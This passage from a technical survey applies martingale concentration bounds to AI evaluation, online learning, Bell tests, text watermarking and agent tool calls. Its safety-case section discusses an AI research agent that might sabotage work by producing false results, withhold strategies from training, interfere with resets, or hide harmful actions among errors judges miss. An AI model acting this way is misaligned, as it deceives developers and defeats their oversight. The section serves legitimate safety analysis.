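K_t(p) is therefore a martingale that starts at 1 and never becomes negative. By Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ, so the evaluator wrongly rejects p with at most that probability. This bound does not depend on how well the gambler does against the other candidates. Conversely, if K_t(p) is a martingale for even one constant stake other than 0, the equation above implies that the conditional mean is p. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas add that an adversary could choose each score's distribution after seeing the stakes, as long as its mean is p.

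This six-round example uses δ = 0.05, so the gambler needs a capital of 20. Against m = 0.4, the gambler starts with a stake of 1, raises it by 0.5 after a gain, up to a maximum of 2, and lowers it by 0.5 after a loss. Against m = 0.8, the stakes are half as large because none may exceed 1/0.8 = 1.25.

| Trial | Score | Stake against 0.4 | Capital against 0.4 | Stake against 0.8 | Capital against 0.8 |
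| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.60 | 0.50 | 1.10 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 3.04 | 0.75 | 1.27 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.43 | 1.00 | 0.63 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 4.62 | 0.75 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 10.17 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 6 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 20.33 | 1.00 | 0.96 |

On the second trial, for example, the capital against 0.4 grows by a factor of 1 + 1.5 × (1 − 0.4) = 1.9. After six trials the evaluator can reject 0.4 but not 0.8. The Azuma-Hoeffding bound cannot exclude 0.4, because the average score is 0.87 and the one-sided margin for six trials is 0.50.

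These bets test only for a mean above the candidate. For a two-sided interval, the gambler can bet half the capital on a higher mean and half on a lower one, and the evaluator rejects the candidate when either half grows to 1/δ.

The Azuma-Hoeffding proof can also be read as a bet, with exp(λ(X_t − m) − λ²/8) as the factor for each score. The logarithm of this factor includes a fixed cost of λ²/8. For small stakes, the logarithm of the betting factor is close to

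λ(X_t − m) − λ²(X_t − m)²/2,

so the cost depends on how far the score actually lies from m. If it is 0.1 away, the cost is 0.005λ² instead of 0.125λ², and the gambler can afford much larger stakes. This is why betting needed so many fewer runs in Asiaee's tests of simplified networks. For fair coin flips there is little to gain, and the simulations by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show intervals of roughly the same width for all the methods.

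### Betting on language model evaluations

*CELEUS* (2026) applies the betting construction to benchmarks whose labels (correct answers) are expensive to obtain. The evaluator runs the model on all N questions in a pool, uses the model's own answer probabilities to predict how likely each answer is to be wrong, then pays for labels one at a time. The sampling rule favours questions where this prediction conflicts with a second indicator of error, which is whether a smaller model gives a different answer.

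Let x_i be 1 if the answer to question i is wrong and 0 otherwise, and let x̂_i be the prediction. If I_t is the question chosen on trial t and q_t(I_t) is its probability, the estimate from that trial is

Z_t = (errors found so far + predicted errors on the remaining questions)/N + (x_{I_t} − x̂_{I_t})/(N q_t(I_t)).

As in the earlier method based on predictions, the weighted last term corrects the prediction errors on average, so the conditional mean of Z_t is the pool's true error rate even if the predictions are bad. The gambler rescales Z_t to lie between 0 and 1 and then bets on it.

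The guarantee for the pool requires that each answer's correctness and prediction stay fixed during the test, and that the sampling probabilities depend only on information already revealed. Every remaining question must keep at least a set fraction of the probability it would have under uniform sampling, 0.4 in the main experiments. To extend the guarantee to a wider population, the researchers assume that the pool is an independent sample from that population and add a Hoeffding margin based on N. They test every possible error rate in the proof, but only a finite grid in the experiments.

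With these weights the correction term can lie anywhere between −2.5 and 2.5, so the Azuma-Hoeffding half-width would be five times its ordinary size. A bound based on betting can be tighter because most corrections are small.

The main experiments used SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and AG News (topics of news articles), with pools of 68,221 to 127,600 questions. The first two rows of the table give medians over six pairs of models, with 50 runs each. The other two rows come from the formulas for uniform draws.

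| Labels needed for a 95% interval of total width 0.05 | SST-2 | MMLU | AG News |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Betting with uniform draws and no predictions | 6,889 | 8,144 | 15,336 |
| *CELEUS* | 3,156 | 3,242 | 5,840 |
| Mixture boundary, ρ = 30 | 3,920 | 3,920 | 3,920 |
| Azuma-Hoeffding, number fixed in advance | 2,952 | 2,952 | 2,952 |

The first row is a weak baseline for the savings of 54%, 60% and 62% that the researchers report. An evaluator who decides beforehand to label 2,952 random questions gets an interval of the same width from Azuma-Hoeffding, with fewer labels than *CELEUS* needs on any of the three benchmarks. Random questions from an independent sample are also an independent sample of the population, so the interval needs no extra margin. Unlike this plan, the mixture boundary lets the evaluator stop at any time. It needs more labels than *CELEUS* on two benchmarks and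 fewer on the third.

Betting does much better when the scores vary little. In another test, a classifier rated the toxicity of generated text from 0 to 1, and the average was only 0.047. *CELEUS* reached the same width after a median of 529 ratings, and betting with uniform draws reached it after about 746. Azuma-Hoeffding would still need 2,952. The 529 may be slightly too low, because the researchers chose the minimum sampling fraction after trying five values on the same data.

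In a simulation of early stopping, the method's intervals missed the true value 2.1% of the time. Intervals from an earlier method, Cer-Eval, missed it 16.1% of the time because Cer-Eval groups the questions using the same results from which it computes the interval. The new method reduces only the number of labels needed. Its sampling rule requires the model's output on every question, so it would save nothing in a test where running the agent is the main expense.

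### Reasons to keep the simpler bound

An evaluator can calculate the Azuma-Hoeffding half-width, or the number of trials needed for a given width, before the first trial. The width of a betting interval depends on a variance that is still unknown at that point, and no simple formula gives the interval's endpoints. A reader can check an Azuma-Hoeffding interval from the average score and the number of trials, but needs every score in order and the staking rule to check a betting interval.

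The evaluator also has to choose that rule before the test. An evaluator who tries several rules on the finished scores and reports the narrowest interval loses the guarantee. Azuma-Hoeffding has no parameters to tune, and for many benchmarks its interval is only slightly wider. At a pass rate of 70%, for example, the large-sample half-width from the empirical Bernstein bound is 8% smaller.

When the conditional mean varies, the simpler bound still covers the average conditional mean, but betting against a fixed candidate can wrongly reject that average. Suppose every score is 0.9 for 500 trials and 0.5 for the next 500, so the average conditional mean is 0.7. A gambler who stakes 0.5 against m = 0.7 in the first half and nothing afterwards multiplies the capital by 1.1 on each of the first 500 trials. The evaluator would then reject 0.7, even though it is the correct value.

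If the conditional mean is fixed but the variance is uncertain, the evaluator can compute both intervals, each with δ/2, and report their overlap. For δ = 0.05, using δ/2 widens the Azuma-Hoeffding interval by 9%, but the overlap can be much narrower if the variance is small.

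## Evaluating a system that changes between trials

A spam filter that trains on every message it sorts has no single error rate to estimate, and neither does an agent whose developer keeps retraining it during deployment. The inequality still bounds how far the average score is likely to be from the average conditional mean. But that mean is taken over many versions of the system, most of them already replaced, and the evaluator has to work out what it implies about the current version.

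### Online learning

In online learning, each new example first tests the current model and then trains it. Let h_0 be the initial model and h_t the model after t examples. On trial t, h_{t−1} predicts the label of a new example and receives a loss X_t, where higher is worse. For a spam filter, the loss might be 1 for an error and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then uses the correct label to produce h_t. The risk R(h) of a model h is its expected loss on a fresh example.

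Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2004), in *On the generalization ability of on-line learning algorithms*, assume that the examples are independent draws from one distribution. The losses can still depend on one another, because each example changes the model that faces the next one. But the history determines h_{t−1}, and the next example is independent of the history, so

E[X_t | F_{t−1}] = R(h_{t−1}).

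The average conditional mean is therefore the average risk of the models h_0, …, h_{n−1}. Each difference X_t − R(h_{t−1}) lies in an interval of length 1 whose ends the history determines. By the range form, with probability at least 1 − δ,

(R(h_0) + … + R(h_{n−1}))/n ≤ (X_1 + … + X_n)/n + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

If the filter makes 120 errors on 1,000 messages, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence that the average risk of the filter's successive versions is at most 0.12 + 0.039, or 0.159. The evaluator needs no separate test set, because every message served as both test and training data.

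The original margin was twice as large. The survey *Online Learning* (2018) gives it as √(2 ln(1/δ)/n), which is 0.077 for 1,000 examples. In an earlier conference version, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues bounded only the size of each difference, which leads to the symmetric form. *Doob Martingales and online learning* (Dekel and Mohan, 2011) gives the smaller margin. This margin comes from the length of the interval, although the paper presents it as a special property of Doob martingales.

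*Provable Guarantees for Gradient-Based Meta-Learning* (2019) points out that the 2004 article proves only a limit on how far the average risk can exceed the average loss. The same argument with the signs reversed limits how far the average risk can fall below the average loss.

The argument also covers some predictions that influence what they predict, such as a forecast of an empty road that may attract drivers to it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) lets each outcome depend on the prediction as well as on the features of the case. The conditional mean of each error is then the current model's expected error if deployed, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. This requires that earlier predictions not affect the outcome. If drivers also remember last week's forecasts, the inequality still bounds the distance between the average error and the average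 conditional mean, but that mean no longer describes how the models would do in a fresh deployment.

### A random model and the last model

Researchers call the step from a sequence of online models to a guarantee about new data online-to-batch conversion. In its simplest version, someone draws one of the n models h_0, …, h_{n−1} uniformly at random and applies it to a new example. Each model has probability 1/n, so the expected loss is

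(1/n) × R(h_0) + … + (1/n) × R(h_{n−1}),

which is exactly the average risk. In the filter example, a randomly drawn version therefore has at most a 15.9% chance of an error on a new message, with 95% confidence over the training sequence.

This limit applies to the risk averaged over the random draw of a version. Suppose the filter had a risk of 0.30 for the first 250 messages and 0.06 for the other 750. The average risk is 0.12, but an evaluator who draws one version and keeps it has a one-in-four chance of getting one with a risk of 0.30.

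If the loss is a convex function of the prediction, such as the squared error of a forecast probability, one can instead combine the models by averaging their predictions. The loss of the averaged prediction is no higher than the average of the models' losses, so the combined model's risk is at most their average risk. This guarantee doesn't hold for pass/fail errors, but the error rate of a majority vote is at most twice the models' average error rate, because at least half the models must be wrong whenever the vote is wrong.

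The bound does not cover h_n, the model produced by the last update. Training used every example, so none was left to test this model. Suppose a bug in the last update makes the filter misclassify everything. The 1,000 recorded losses and the bound would not change, but R(h_n) would be 1. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues therefore leave the last model out of the average. In practice, it is often the best model in the sequence, but concluding that it is requires an assumption about the learning algorithm. An evaluator can avoid that assumption by stopping training and testing the last model on new examples.

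The evaluator can also look for a good model among the earlier ones. At least one of them has a risk no higher than the average, and Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give a rule for finding one whose risk is not much higher. The evaluator scores each model on all the examples that arrived after it, which had no part in its training, adds a penalty that is larger when there are fewer such examples, and chooses the model with the lowest total. With 1,000 examples this takes about half a million predictions, and late models are at a disadvantage because they have few test examples.

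The average risk can also be compared with that of a fixed rival. An algorithm's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of one fixed model u on the same examples, and for many algorithms there is a proven upper limit B on it. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) combines such a limit with Azuma's inequality. Using the range form, and giving half of δ to the algorithm's losses and half to those of u, the average risk is at most

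R(u) + B/n + √(2 ln(2/δ)/n).

For 10,000 examples, a regret limit of 100 and δ = 0.05, the bound is R(u) + 0.037. As the textbook notes, it again applies to the average over the successive models, not to any single one.

### Bell tests

Physicists face the problem of a changing system when they test whether nature obeys local realism. Under local realism, no influence travels faster than light, and physical properties exist before anyone measures them. Quantum theory predicts correlations between distant particles that no local realist theory can produce. To check this prediction, physicists repeat a measurement many times. A defender of local realism can object that the behavior of the particles or the equipment might depend on earlier rounds, a possibility known as the memory loophole.

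The most common test can be described as a game for two separated stations. In each trial, each station receives a random input bit and must output +1 or −1 before any signal about the other station's input could arrive. The stations win if their outputs are equal, except when both inputs are 1, when the outputs must differ.

Under local realism, the stations win with probability at most 3/4. Just before the inputs arrive, each station's state determines what it would output for either input. Call these outputs x_0 and x_1 at the first station, and y_0 and y_1 at the second. To win for every pair of inputs, the stations would need

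x_0 = y_0, x_0 = y_1, x_1 = y_0 and x_1 ≠ y_1.

The three equalities make all four outputs equal, which contradicts the last condition. The stations can therefore win for at most three of the four input pairs. Each pair has probability 1/4, so their winning probability is at most 3/4. Quantum theory allows a winning probability of about 0.854.

The argument holds even if the stations' states depend on everything that happened in earlier trials, because the next inputs are fresh coin tosses. Local realism then implies that m_t ≤ 3/4 given any history. The number of wins minus 3n/4 is therefore a supermartingale, as was the number of forbidden actions minus its permitted average in the earlier safety example.

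Experimenters used to report how many standard deviations separated their data from the local limit. *Asymptotically optimal data analysis for rejecting local realism* (2011) calls this a serious deficiency, because such figures don't account for memory or drift during the experiment. Gill's *Time, Finite Statistics, and Bell's Fifth Position* (2003) replaced the independence assumption with a martingale argument. Gill wanted to bet safely against Luigi Accardi, who claimed that a network of ordinary computers could reproduce the quantum correlations.

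Gill's version of the game lets the opponent program the computers in any way. Between trials, the computers can exchange all their data, including past inputs, and the opponent can rewrite the programs. During a trial, neither computer may learn the other's input. Gill does not assume that the computers behave the same way in every trial, and relies only on the randomness of his own coin tosses. An evaluator who draws test items at random is in the same position, because the random draws establish the condition on the mean and the evaluator does not have to assume that the system satisfies it.

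He counted the trials with equal outputs for one input pair and subtracted the number with equal outputs for the other three. Under local realism, each trial changes this difference by −1, 0 or 1, with a conditional mean of at most 0. The range is 2, so after N trials the difference reaches k√N with probability at most exp(−k²/2). Quantum theory predicts a difference of about N/10, and for 15,000 trials the opponent's chance of reaching it is below 10^(−32). Counting wins instead would have lowered the bound from exp(−75) to exp(−300), because a win count has a range of 1 per trial and the same expected excess.

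### The Delft experiment

In *Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, Hensen, Bernien and colleagues (2015) reported the first experiment to close the main loopholes at the same time. They used single electrons in two diamonds 1.3 kilometres apart at Delft University of Technology. A third station signalled when the electrons were ready, which happened only a few times an hour. In 220 hours they completed 245 trials and won 196 (80%), whereas local realism allows at most 183.75 wins on average.

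The p-value is an upper limit on the probability of at least 196 wins under any local theory. It depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Allows memory | p-value for 196 wins in 245 trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent trials and a normal approximation | No | 0.019 |
| Binomial tail with success probability 3/4 | Yes | 0.039 |
| Azuma-Hoeffding, range form | Yes | 0.29 |
| Azuma-Hoeffding, symmetric form with c_t = 3/4 | Yes | 0.58 |

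Hensen and colleagues reported the first two. The second also accounts for the small measured bias of the random number generators. The binomial tail is valid with memory, just as it was for a claimed limit on the failure rate. Elkouss and Wehner (2015) prove this result in *(Nearly) optimal P-values for all Bell inequalities* and extend it to imperfect random inputs. They add that a local strategy without memory attains the bound, so memory gives a local theory no advantage in a game with only wins and losses. Memory can help in games with graded scores, for which they use the sharper inequality of Bentkus.

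The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality would have left this experiment inconclusive. Elkouss and Wehner calculated that reaching a p-value of 0.039 with the version used earlier would have required a stronger correlation than quantum theory permits. Their figure corresponds to the symmetric form. The range form would have required 204 wins instead of 196, which quantum theory permits but the apparatus was unlikely to produce.

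The ready signal let the experimenters discard failed attempts without biasing the result. A local theory may control which attempts count, even based on earlier trials, as long as the signal is independent of the new inputs. If the stations could drop trials after receiving their inputs, they could keep the ones they were likely to win. An evaluator who discards failed agent runs likewise needs to keep the decision to count a run separate from its result.

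The input bits must be unpredictable, but they can have a small bias. Hensen, Kalb and colleagues (2016), in *Loophole-free Bell test using electron spins in diamond*, show that if each generator has an average bias of at most τ, the limit on the winning probability rises from 3/4 to 3/4 + τ − τ². They measured a bias below 0.0001, so the limit hardly changed. For their second run, they also combined each quantum random bit with bits from Twitter messages.

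That run had 237 wins in 300 trials and a p-value of 0.061. Treating both runs as one test gives 433 wins in 545 trials and a p-value of 0.008. Treating them as fully independent tests and combining their p-values gives 0.017. Hensen and colleagues describe these two analyses as extreme interpretations of a subtle situation. Gill (2021) writes in *Comment on "Quantum correlations are weaved by the spinors of the Euclidean primitives"* that all four of the well-known loophole-free experiments of 2015 used refinements of his martingale method.

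### What follows when rounds differ

A small p-value is evidence that the winning probability exceeded 3/4 on at least some trials. It does not estimate the average winning probability, which matters to someone who wants to use the equipment rather than refute a theory.

Bancal and Sekatski (2022), in *Simple Buehler-optimal confidence intervals on the average success probability*, study independent rounds with different success probabilities. They find the highest valid lower limit on the average success probability among limits that depend only on the number of successes and never fall when that number rises. For δ up to 1/4, this limit equals the exact binomial limit, except when there is exactly one success, where it is δ/n. With one success in 20 rounds and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.250%. The binomial formula gives 0.256%, which is slightly too high, and Hoeffding's inequality gives no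 useful limit.

When rounds depend on one another, Bancal and Sekatski distinguish the average success probability over many repetitions of the whole experiment from the average in the run that took place. A single run can estimate only the latter. They define it by conditioning each round's success probability on the earlier results, so it is the average conditional mean.

They then state that their intervals also apply to this average, which isn't true in general. They use the exact binomial limits as upper limits on the failure probability after zero or one failures in 1,000 trials. For the agent described earlier, whose failure probability drops to 0 at two carefully chosen points, the average failure probability exceeds those limits in 7.6% of runs, more than the δ of 5%. The binomial tail is still valid for testing a limit that applies to every trial, such as 3/4, but it can fail for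 estimating an average because a system's success probability can depend on the number of successes so far.

For the 196 wins in Delft, Bancal and Sekatski's one-sided 95% lower limit is about 0.753, but it assumes independent trials. The Azuma-Hoeffding limit, which allows memory, is 0.722, or 0.742 for both runs together. The experimenters could reject the hypothesis that the win probability was at most 3/4 on every trial, but they cannot conclude from this inequality that the average win probability exceeded 3/4.

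### A safety case with continued training

In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider an AI system that changes because its developers keep training it. A safety case is the reasoning and evidence for believing that a system is safe in a particular setting. Their sketch concerns an agent that does AI research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for example by producing false results. The agent would work in an offline datacentre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and send back something like a research paper. The developers would then reset the datacentre.

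They would train the agent through debate, using the prover and estimator described earlier, and continue this training during deployment. Debates would assess every action, and the developers would retrain the model every k steps. The argument has four main claims:

- Training has brought the debaters close to a global equilibrium, where neither could gain much by changing its policy.
- In any such equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases.
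- Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit ε during deployment.
- At that error rate, the system cannot cause an unacceptable outcome.

Each claim needs further assumptions. The debaters must not withhold good strategies to keep training from reinforcing them, and Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to guarantee this. Human judgements, and the model that simulates them, must be free of large systematic errors. The debate protocol must prevent a debater from winning with a false argument whose flaw is too hard to find, and the protocol they have in mind also requires stable arguments. The setting must be low-stakes, meaning that a few bad actions can do only a little damage.

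To support the last claim, Buhl and colleagues assume that every error is as harmful as possible and that sabotage takes at least Z bad actions. They propose calculating the expected number of bad actions in a run and comparing it with Z. But a low expected number doesn't determine how likely a run is to have far more bad actions. A martingale bound could limit that probability, though their sketch doesn't include one.

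Score each bad action as 1 and every other action as 0, and let m_t be the conditional error rate of action t given everything before it, including the latest retraining. The inequality gives

P(number of bad actions ≥ m_1 + … + m_n + a) ≤ exp(−2a²/n).

The agent may coordinate its actions in any way, and retraining may change it at any time. If training keeps every m_t at or below ε, their sum is at most εn. For 10,000 actions and ε = 0.1%, the expected number of bad actions is therefore at most 10. The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality implies that the actual number is below 196 with probability at least 99.9%, and Freedman's inequality lowers that limit to 25. If sabotage requires 50 bad actions, its probability is at most 0.73 by the Azuma-Hoeffding inequality and at most about 10^(−15) by Freedman's.

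These figures require the limit ε to hold after every possible history, not just on average over many deployments. Suppose that in one deployment out of 1,000 the agent decides at the start to sabotage everything. The average error rate is 0.1%, but the probability of 10,000 bad actions is also 0.1%, not 10^(−15).

The definition of history also matters. If the agent responds deterministically to each situation and the history includes that situation, m_t is either 0 or 1, so a limit between 0 and 1 can hold only if the agent never errs. Randomly drawn questions avoid this problem if the draw counts as part of the trial, as it does for generalized accuracy. The situations inside the datacentre are not drawn at random, since each results from the agent's earlier actions. The developers would need another reason to believe that the sum of the conditional error rates stays small.

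Continued training might provide part of that reason, but it works with a delay. If a new kind of task makes the agent fail every time, it can take up to k bad actions before the next retraining. Buhl and colleagues also give a version of their argument in terms of regret, in which the total loss over T actions is on the order of

ρk√T + ρε′T,

where ρ is the most that a single decision can cost. The first term reflects the delay, and the second grows in proportion to the number of actions. Over enough runs, even a low error rate produces Z bad actions, so the sketch requires isolated runs in which errors cannot build on those of earlier runs. It acknowledges that an agent might interfere with the resets.

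The developers could estimate the error rate from the debates themselves, as in online learning. With 10,000 assessed actions, the average conditional rate of detected errors exceeds the observed rate by at most 1.2 percentage points, with 95% confidence. That margin is 12 times the example's limit of 0.1%, so the developers would again need a variance-based bound. The estimate covers the versions that took those actions but not the version produced by the latest retraining. It also misses errors the judges fail to recognise, and Buhl and colleagues are mainly worried about an agent that concentrates its harmful actions among those errors.

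### One catastrophic error

If a single bad action is enough to cause a catastrophe, a bound on how far the number of bad actions strays from its expected value offers no protection. An agent that independently has a 0.1% chance of error on each of 10,000 actions makes at least one error with probability 99.995%. Bounding total harm instead of the number of errors has the same problem. If one action can cause harm of up to ρ, each term in the total has a range of ρ. For 10,000 actions and δ = 0.001, the Azuma-Hoeffding margin is 186ρ, the harm of 186 worst-case actions.

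The probability of at least one bad action is at most the expected number of bad actions, and proving this doesn't require a martingale. Over 10,000 actions, the probability stays below 1% if every conditional error rate is below one in a million. Supporting that rate by testing alone would take about three million trials without an error, and the result would apply only to the versions tested.

Buhl and colleagues accept that their argument covers only low-stakes settings. In high-stakes settings, they write, developers cannot rely on retraining after a mistake, because the first mistake may be catastrophic. They suggest, among other things, applying similar training to candidate actions before the agent carries any of them out. They think this would reduce the expected harm but not completely repair the argument.

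## Steps within one generated text or agent run

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token changes the probabilities of all the later ones. An agent's tool calls depend on one another in the same way. If every step gets a score X_t, the total differs from its overall expected value by

X_1 + … + X_n − E[X_1 + … + X_n] = M_n + (m_1 + … + m_n − E[m_1 + … + m_n]).

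The Azuma-Hoeffding inequality bounds only M_n, the sum of the martingale differences X_t − m_t. The sum of the terms X_t − E[X_t] also includes the difference between the sum of the conditional means m_t and its expectation. This difference is zero only if the conditional means add up to the same constant in every run. Otherwise, it is a mistake to apply the inequality as if the terms X_t − E[X_t] were martingale differences.

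A one-sided bound requires only a limit on the conditional means, as with the earlier limits on failure probabilities. If every conditional mean is at least g, the total is at least ng + M_n.

Anyone who controls the rule for sampling a model's tokens can calculate the conditional means exactly. No such rule gives the conditional means for the quality of an agent's answers, so researchers have to make assumptions about them.

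### The probability of a generated text

Sima, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Foundations of Online Temperature Sampling*, study a setting called the temperature, which controls how varied a model's text is. Let p_t(w) be the model's probability for token w at step t. At temperature T, the sampler draws w with probability

q_t(w) = p_t(w)^(1/T) / Σ_v p_t(v)^(1/T).

A higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be chosen. The goal is to make the text as varied as possible while keeping the cross-entropy, the expected value of −ln p_t(w_t), at or below an average of γ per token. If all the p_t were known in advance, a single temperature for the whole text would be best. The proposed method, Entropic Online Sampling, re-estimates this temperature before every token from the distributions so far.

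Take X_t = ln p_t(w_t) as the score of the sampled token. The sampler has both p_t and q_t before it draws, so it can compute

m_t = Σ_w q_t(w) ln p_t(w).

It also excludes tokens whose probability is below a floor ρ, so X_t lies between −L and 0, where L = ln(1/ρ). Both conditions of the range form therefore hold by construction. The scores X_t add up to the log-probability of the whole text, and with probability at least 1 − δ this total lies within

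L√((n/2) ln(2/δ))

of m_1 + … + m_n. In the experiments ρ was 10^(−4) and n was 1,024, so L is 9.2. At δ = 0.05, the margin is 400 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 0.39 per token. This is wide, since a budget of 0.9 nats per token allows only 922 in total. If the sampler never exceeds that budget, Freedman's inequality reduces the margin to about 250 for texts less probable than expected, because a small average of −ln p_t(w_t) also limits its variance.

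Sima and colleagues use the bound to show that a cross-entropy budget is nearly equivalent to requiring the text to have probability at least e^(−γn). They assume that the sampled tokens do not affect the later p_t, which makes the scores independent, so Hoeffding's original inequality would be enough. The bound also holds for ordinary generation, where every token affects the later p_t, because the proof centres each score on its conditional mean. In ordinary generation, the sum of these conditional means is random.

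For example, suppose the opening token commits the model to either a form letter or a story, with equal probability, and later tokens have an expected log-probability of −0.1 each in the letter and −1.7 each in the story. Over 1,024 tokens, the conditional means add up to about −102 for the letter and −1,741 for the story, and the overall expectation is −922. In at least 95% of texts, the total log-probability is within 400 nats of the sum for its own branch, and therefore more than 400 nats from the overall expectation.

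In the experiments, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered questions at a single temperature, calibrated on other questions to meet a budget of 0.9. The average cross-entropy, which is the average conditional mean with its sign reversed, had a standard deviation of 0.33 nats across questions. Entropic Online Sampling reduced this to 0.07 but exceeded the budget, averaging 1.01. The inequality does not limit this excess, because the excess is in the conditional means themselves. A version that aimed 10% lower averaged 0.89.

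The method did reduce repetition. With a budget of 0.9, about 0.9% of 16-word blocks nearly repeated an earlier block, compared with 1.6% for a fixed temperature at the same cross-entropy.

### The watermarked share of a text

A provider can watermark a model's text by using a secret key to influence which tokens the model draws. In the Gumbel-max watermark, the key and the last few tokens determine a number U_w between 0 and 1 for every possible next token w. The model then picks the token with the largest U_w^(1/p_t(w)), where p_t(w) is the model's usual probability for w. This still gives each token its usual probability. A verifier with the key can compute Y_t, the number for the token that appears. If someone chose that token without the key, Y_t is uniform between 0 and 1 whatever the history. For a watermarked token, Y_t tends to be closer to 1.

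Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Estimation of Watermark Proportions in Hybrid AI-Human Texts*, estimate how much of the signal remains when a text mixes watermarked and human writing. Let s be the share of the Y_t that still carry the watermark. Their model is

P(Y_t ≤ x | F_{t−1}) = (1 − s)x + sF_t(x),

where F_t(x) is the probability that a watermarked token has Y_t ≤ x. The first part follows from the design of the key. F_t depends on the model's token probabilities, which the verifier usually can't see, and the constant share s is an assumption. It may fail if an editor revises some parts of a text more heavily than others.

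The simplest estimator uses the fact that watermarked tokens rarely have low values:

ŝ = 1 − (share of tokens with Y_t ≤ x)/x.

If the model always chooses between two equally likely tokens, F_t(x) = x². With s = 0.4 and x = 0.1, the expected share of low values is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.01 = 6.4%, so the estimate centres on 0.36. A better estimator corrects this bias by estimating the average of F_t from watermarked text generated by a similar model.

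To bound the random error, Li and colleagues score each low value as 1 and subtract its conditional mean, which can vary from token to token. The differences are uncorrelated, so their variances add. For 500 tokens in the example, the simple estimator's average absolute error is at most 0.15 by the theorem, including the bias of 0.04. The Azuma-Hoeffding half-width for the share of low values is 0.061. Dividing by x = 0.1 gives a half-width of 0.61 for s, which is too wide to be useful.

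Their best estimator uses a weighted average of all the values, with weights that depend on s. The proof must therefore bound the error for many weight functions at once, so it applies martingale bounds on a fine grid of candidate shares. Here too, each term is a weighted value minus its conditional mean, and the limits on the weights determine its range. The proof accounts separately for the error from the difference between this text's average F_t and the estimate from other texts.

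The share s is a share of the values Y_t, not of words. If each Y_t depends on a token and the four before it, changing one token can destroy the signal in five of these values.

Sometimes even a very precise average does not determine s, the share of tokens that are watermarked. The green-red list watermark, a common method, secretly marks part of the vocabulary as green at each step and favours those tokens. Suppose half the vocabulary is green and 60% of a long text's tokens are green. Then s could be 20% if watermarked tokens are always green, or 50% if they are green 70% of the time. More text does not help distinguish these cases.

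In tests with three open models on continuations of web text, the best estimator had an average error of 0.004 to 0.005 for the Gumbel-max watermark at temperature 1. A method that tries to locate the watermarked tokens had errors of 0.20 to 0.26. At temperature 0.7, where tokens are more predictable and the signal is weaker, the best estimator's error rose to between 0.026 and 0.075.

### Errors across tool calls

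*Information Fidelity in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Fan, Tan and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that use the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting language models to tools and data. Each response gets a distortion score between 0 and 1. One part of the score measures how far the facts in the response differ from the expected facts. The other uses embeddings, which are numerical representations of text, to measure how far the response differs in meaning from the expected text. The main experiments weight both parts equally.

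Let S_n be the total distortion over n calls. Like the proof of McDiarmid's inequality, theirs uses a Doob martingale, here Z_t = E[S_n | F_t]. It runs from E[S_n] to S_n, so subtracting the overall expectation is correct. The cost is that each step of the martingale includes more than the surprise in one response:

Z_t − Z_{t−1} = (X_t − m_t) + (change in the expected distortion of all later calls).

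The first part has a range of at most 1 because distortion is between 0 and 1. The second part could be nearly as large as the number of remaining calls, so Fan and colleagues assume that influence fades. If two runs agree up to some call and then differ, the distortions may differ by at most 1 at that call and by at most α, αβ, αβ², … at the following calls. (This is for a simple chain of calls. The paper also allows one response to influence several later queries directly.) Each step is then at most

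c = 1 + α/(1 − β),

and the theorem states that S_n exceeds E[S_n] by √(2nc² ln(1/δ)) or more with probability at most δ. The approach resembles that of Kontorovich and Ramanan for fading influence.

With α = 1 and the paper's standard value β = 0.7, c is 4.33. For ten calls and δ = 0.05, the theorem's bound allows an excess of 33.5, but the total distortion of ten calls cannot be more than 10. The range form would halve the excess to 16.8, which is still above that maximum. If the average distortion is 0.5 per call, as in the experiments, the theorem's bound becomes informative only after about 450 calls, or about 110 with the range form. The longest runs in the experiments had 60 calls.

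The researchers compare their data with curves that replace c² = 18.8 with a "calibrated" value of about 1.1 for ten calls, which shrinks the margin by a factor of about four. They justify this partly by noting that late calls have fewer successors to influence, but accounting for that in the proof lowers the average of c² over ten calls only to 11.6. The data stayed well below the calibrated curves, but those curves do not follow from the theorem.

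The experiments used three models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters and tools that always returned the same answer to the same query. Across 50 runs of ten calls per model, average total distortion was between 4.9 and 5.3, with standard deviations of 0.34 to 0.46. The total grew roughly in proportion to the number of calls. The paper says its results rule out exponential growth of errors, but this follows without a martingale because a sum of n numbers between 0 and 1 cannot exceed n.

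To check the fading assumption, the researchers fitted a decay rate to the correlations between distortions at different calls and obtained 0.68 to 0.71. As with Kontorovich and Ramanan's bound, the limit must hold after every possible history, and observed correlations cannot establish that. If an agent copies the wrong customer number in its first call and then answers every later query about the wrong customer, the influence of that first error does not fade.

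The paper's advice to check the agent against authoritative sources about every nine calls comes from the assumed decay, since 0.7^9 is the first power of 0.7 below 0.05. The reported 80% reduction in distortion comes from measuring errors differently, with all the weight on similarity of meaning instead of on matching facts. The change in weighting does not make the answers more accurate.

### Confidence across model layers

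A transformer, the usual kind of language model, processes each token through a stack of layers. In *HyperLens*, Lu, Fan and Xu (2026) measure how the model's confidence changes from layer to layer. They pass the internal state after a given layer directly through the model's last few layers and read off the probabilities for the next token. Confidence is the total probability of the top few tokens, averaged over the text.

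The theory uses the logarithm of the odds that the next token is among these top few, called the margin. Let X_t be the increase in the margin for token t from one layer to the next. The first theorem says that the average margin over n tokens fails to increase with probability at most

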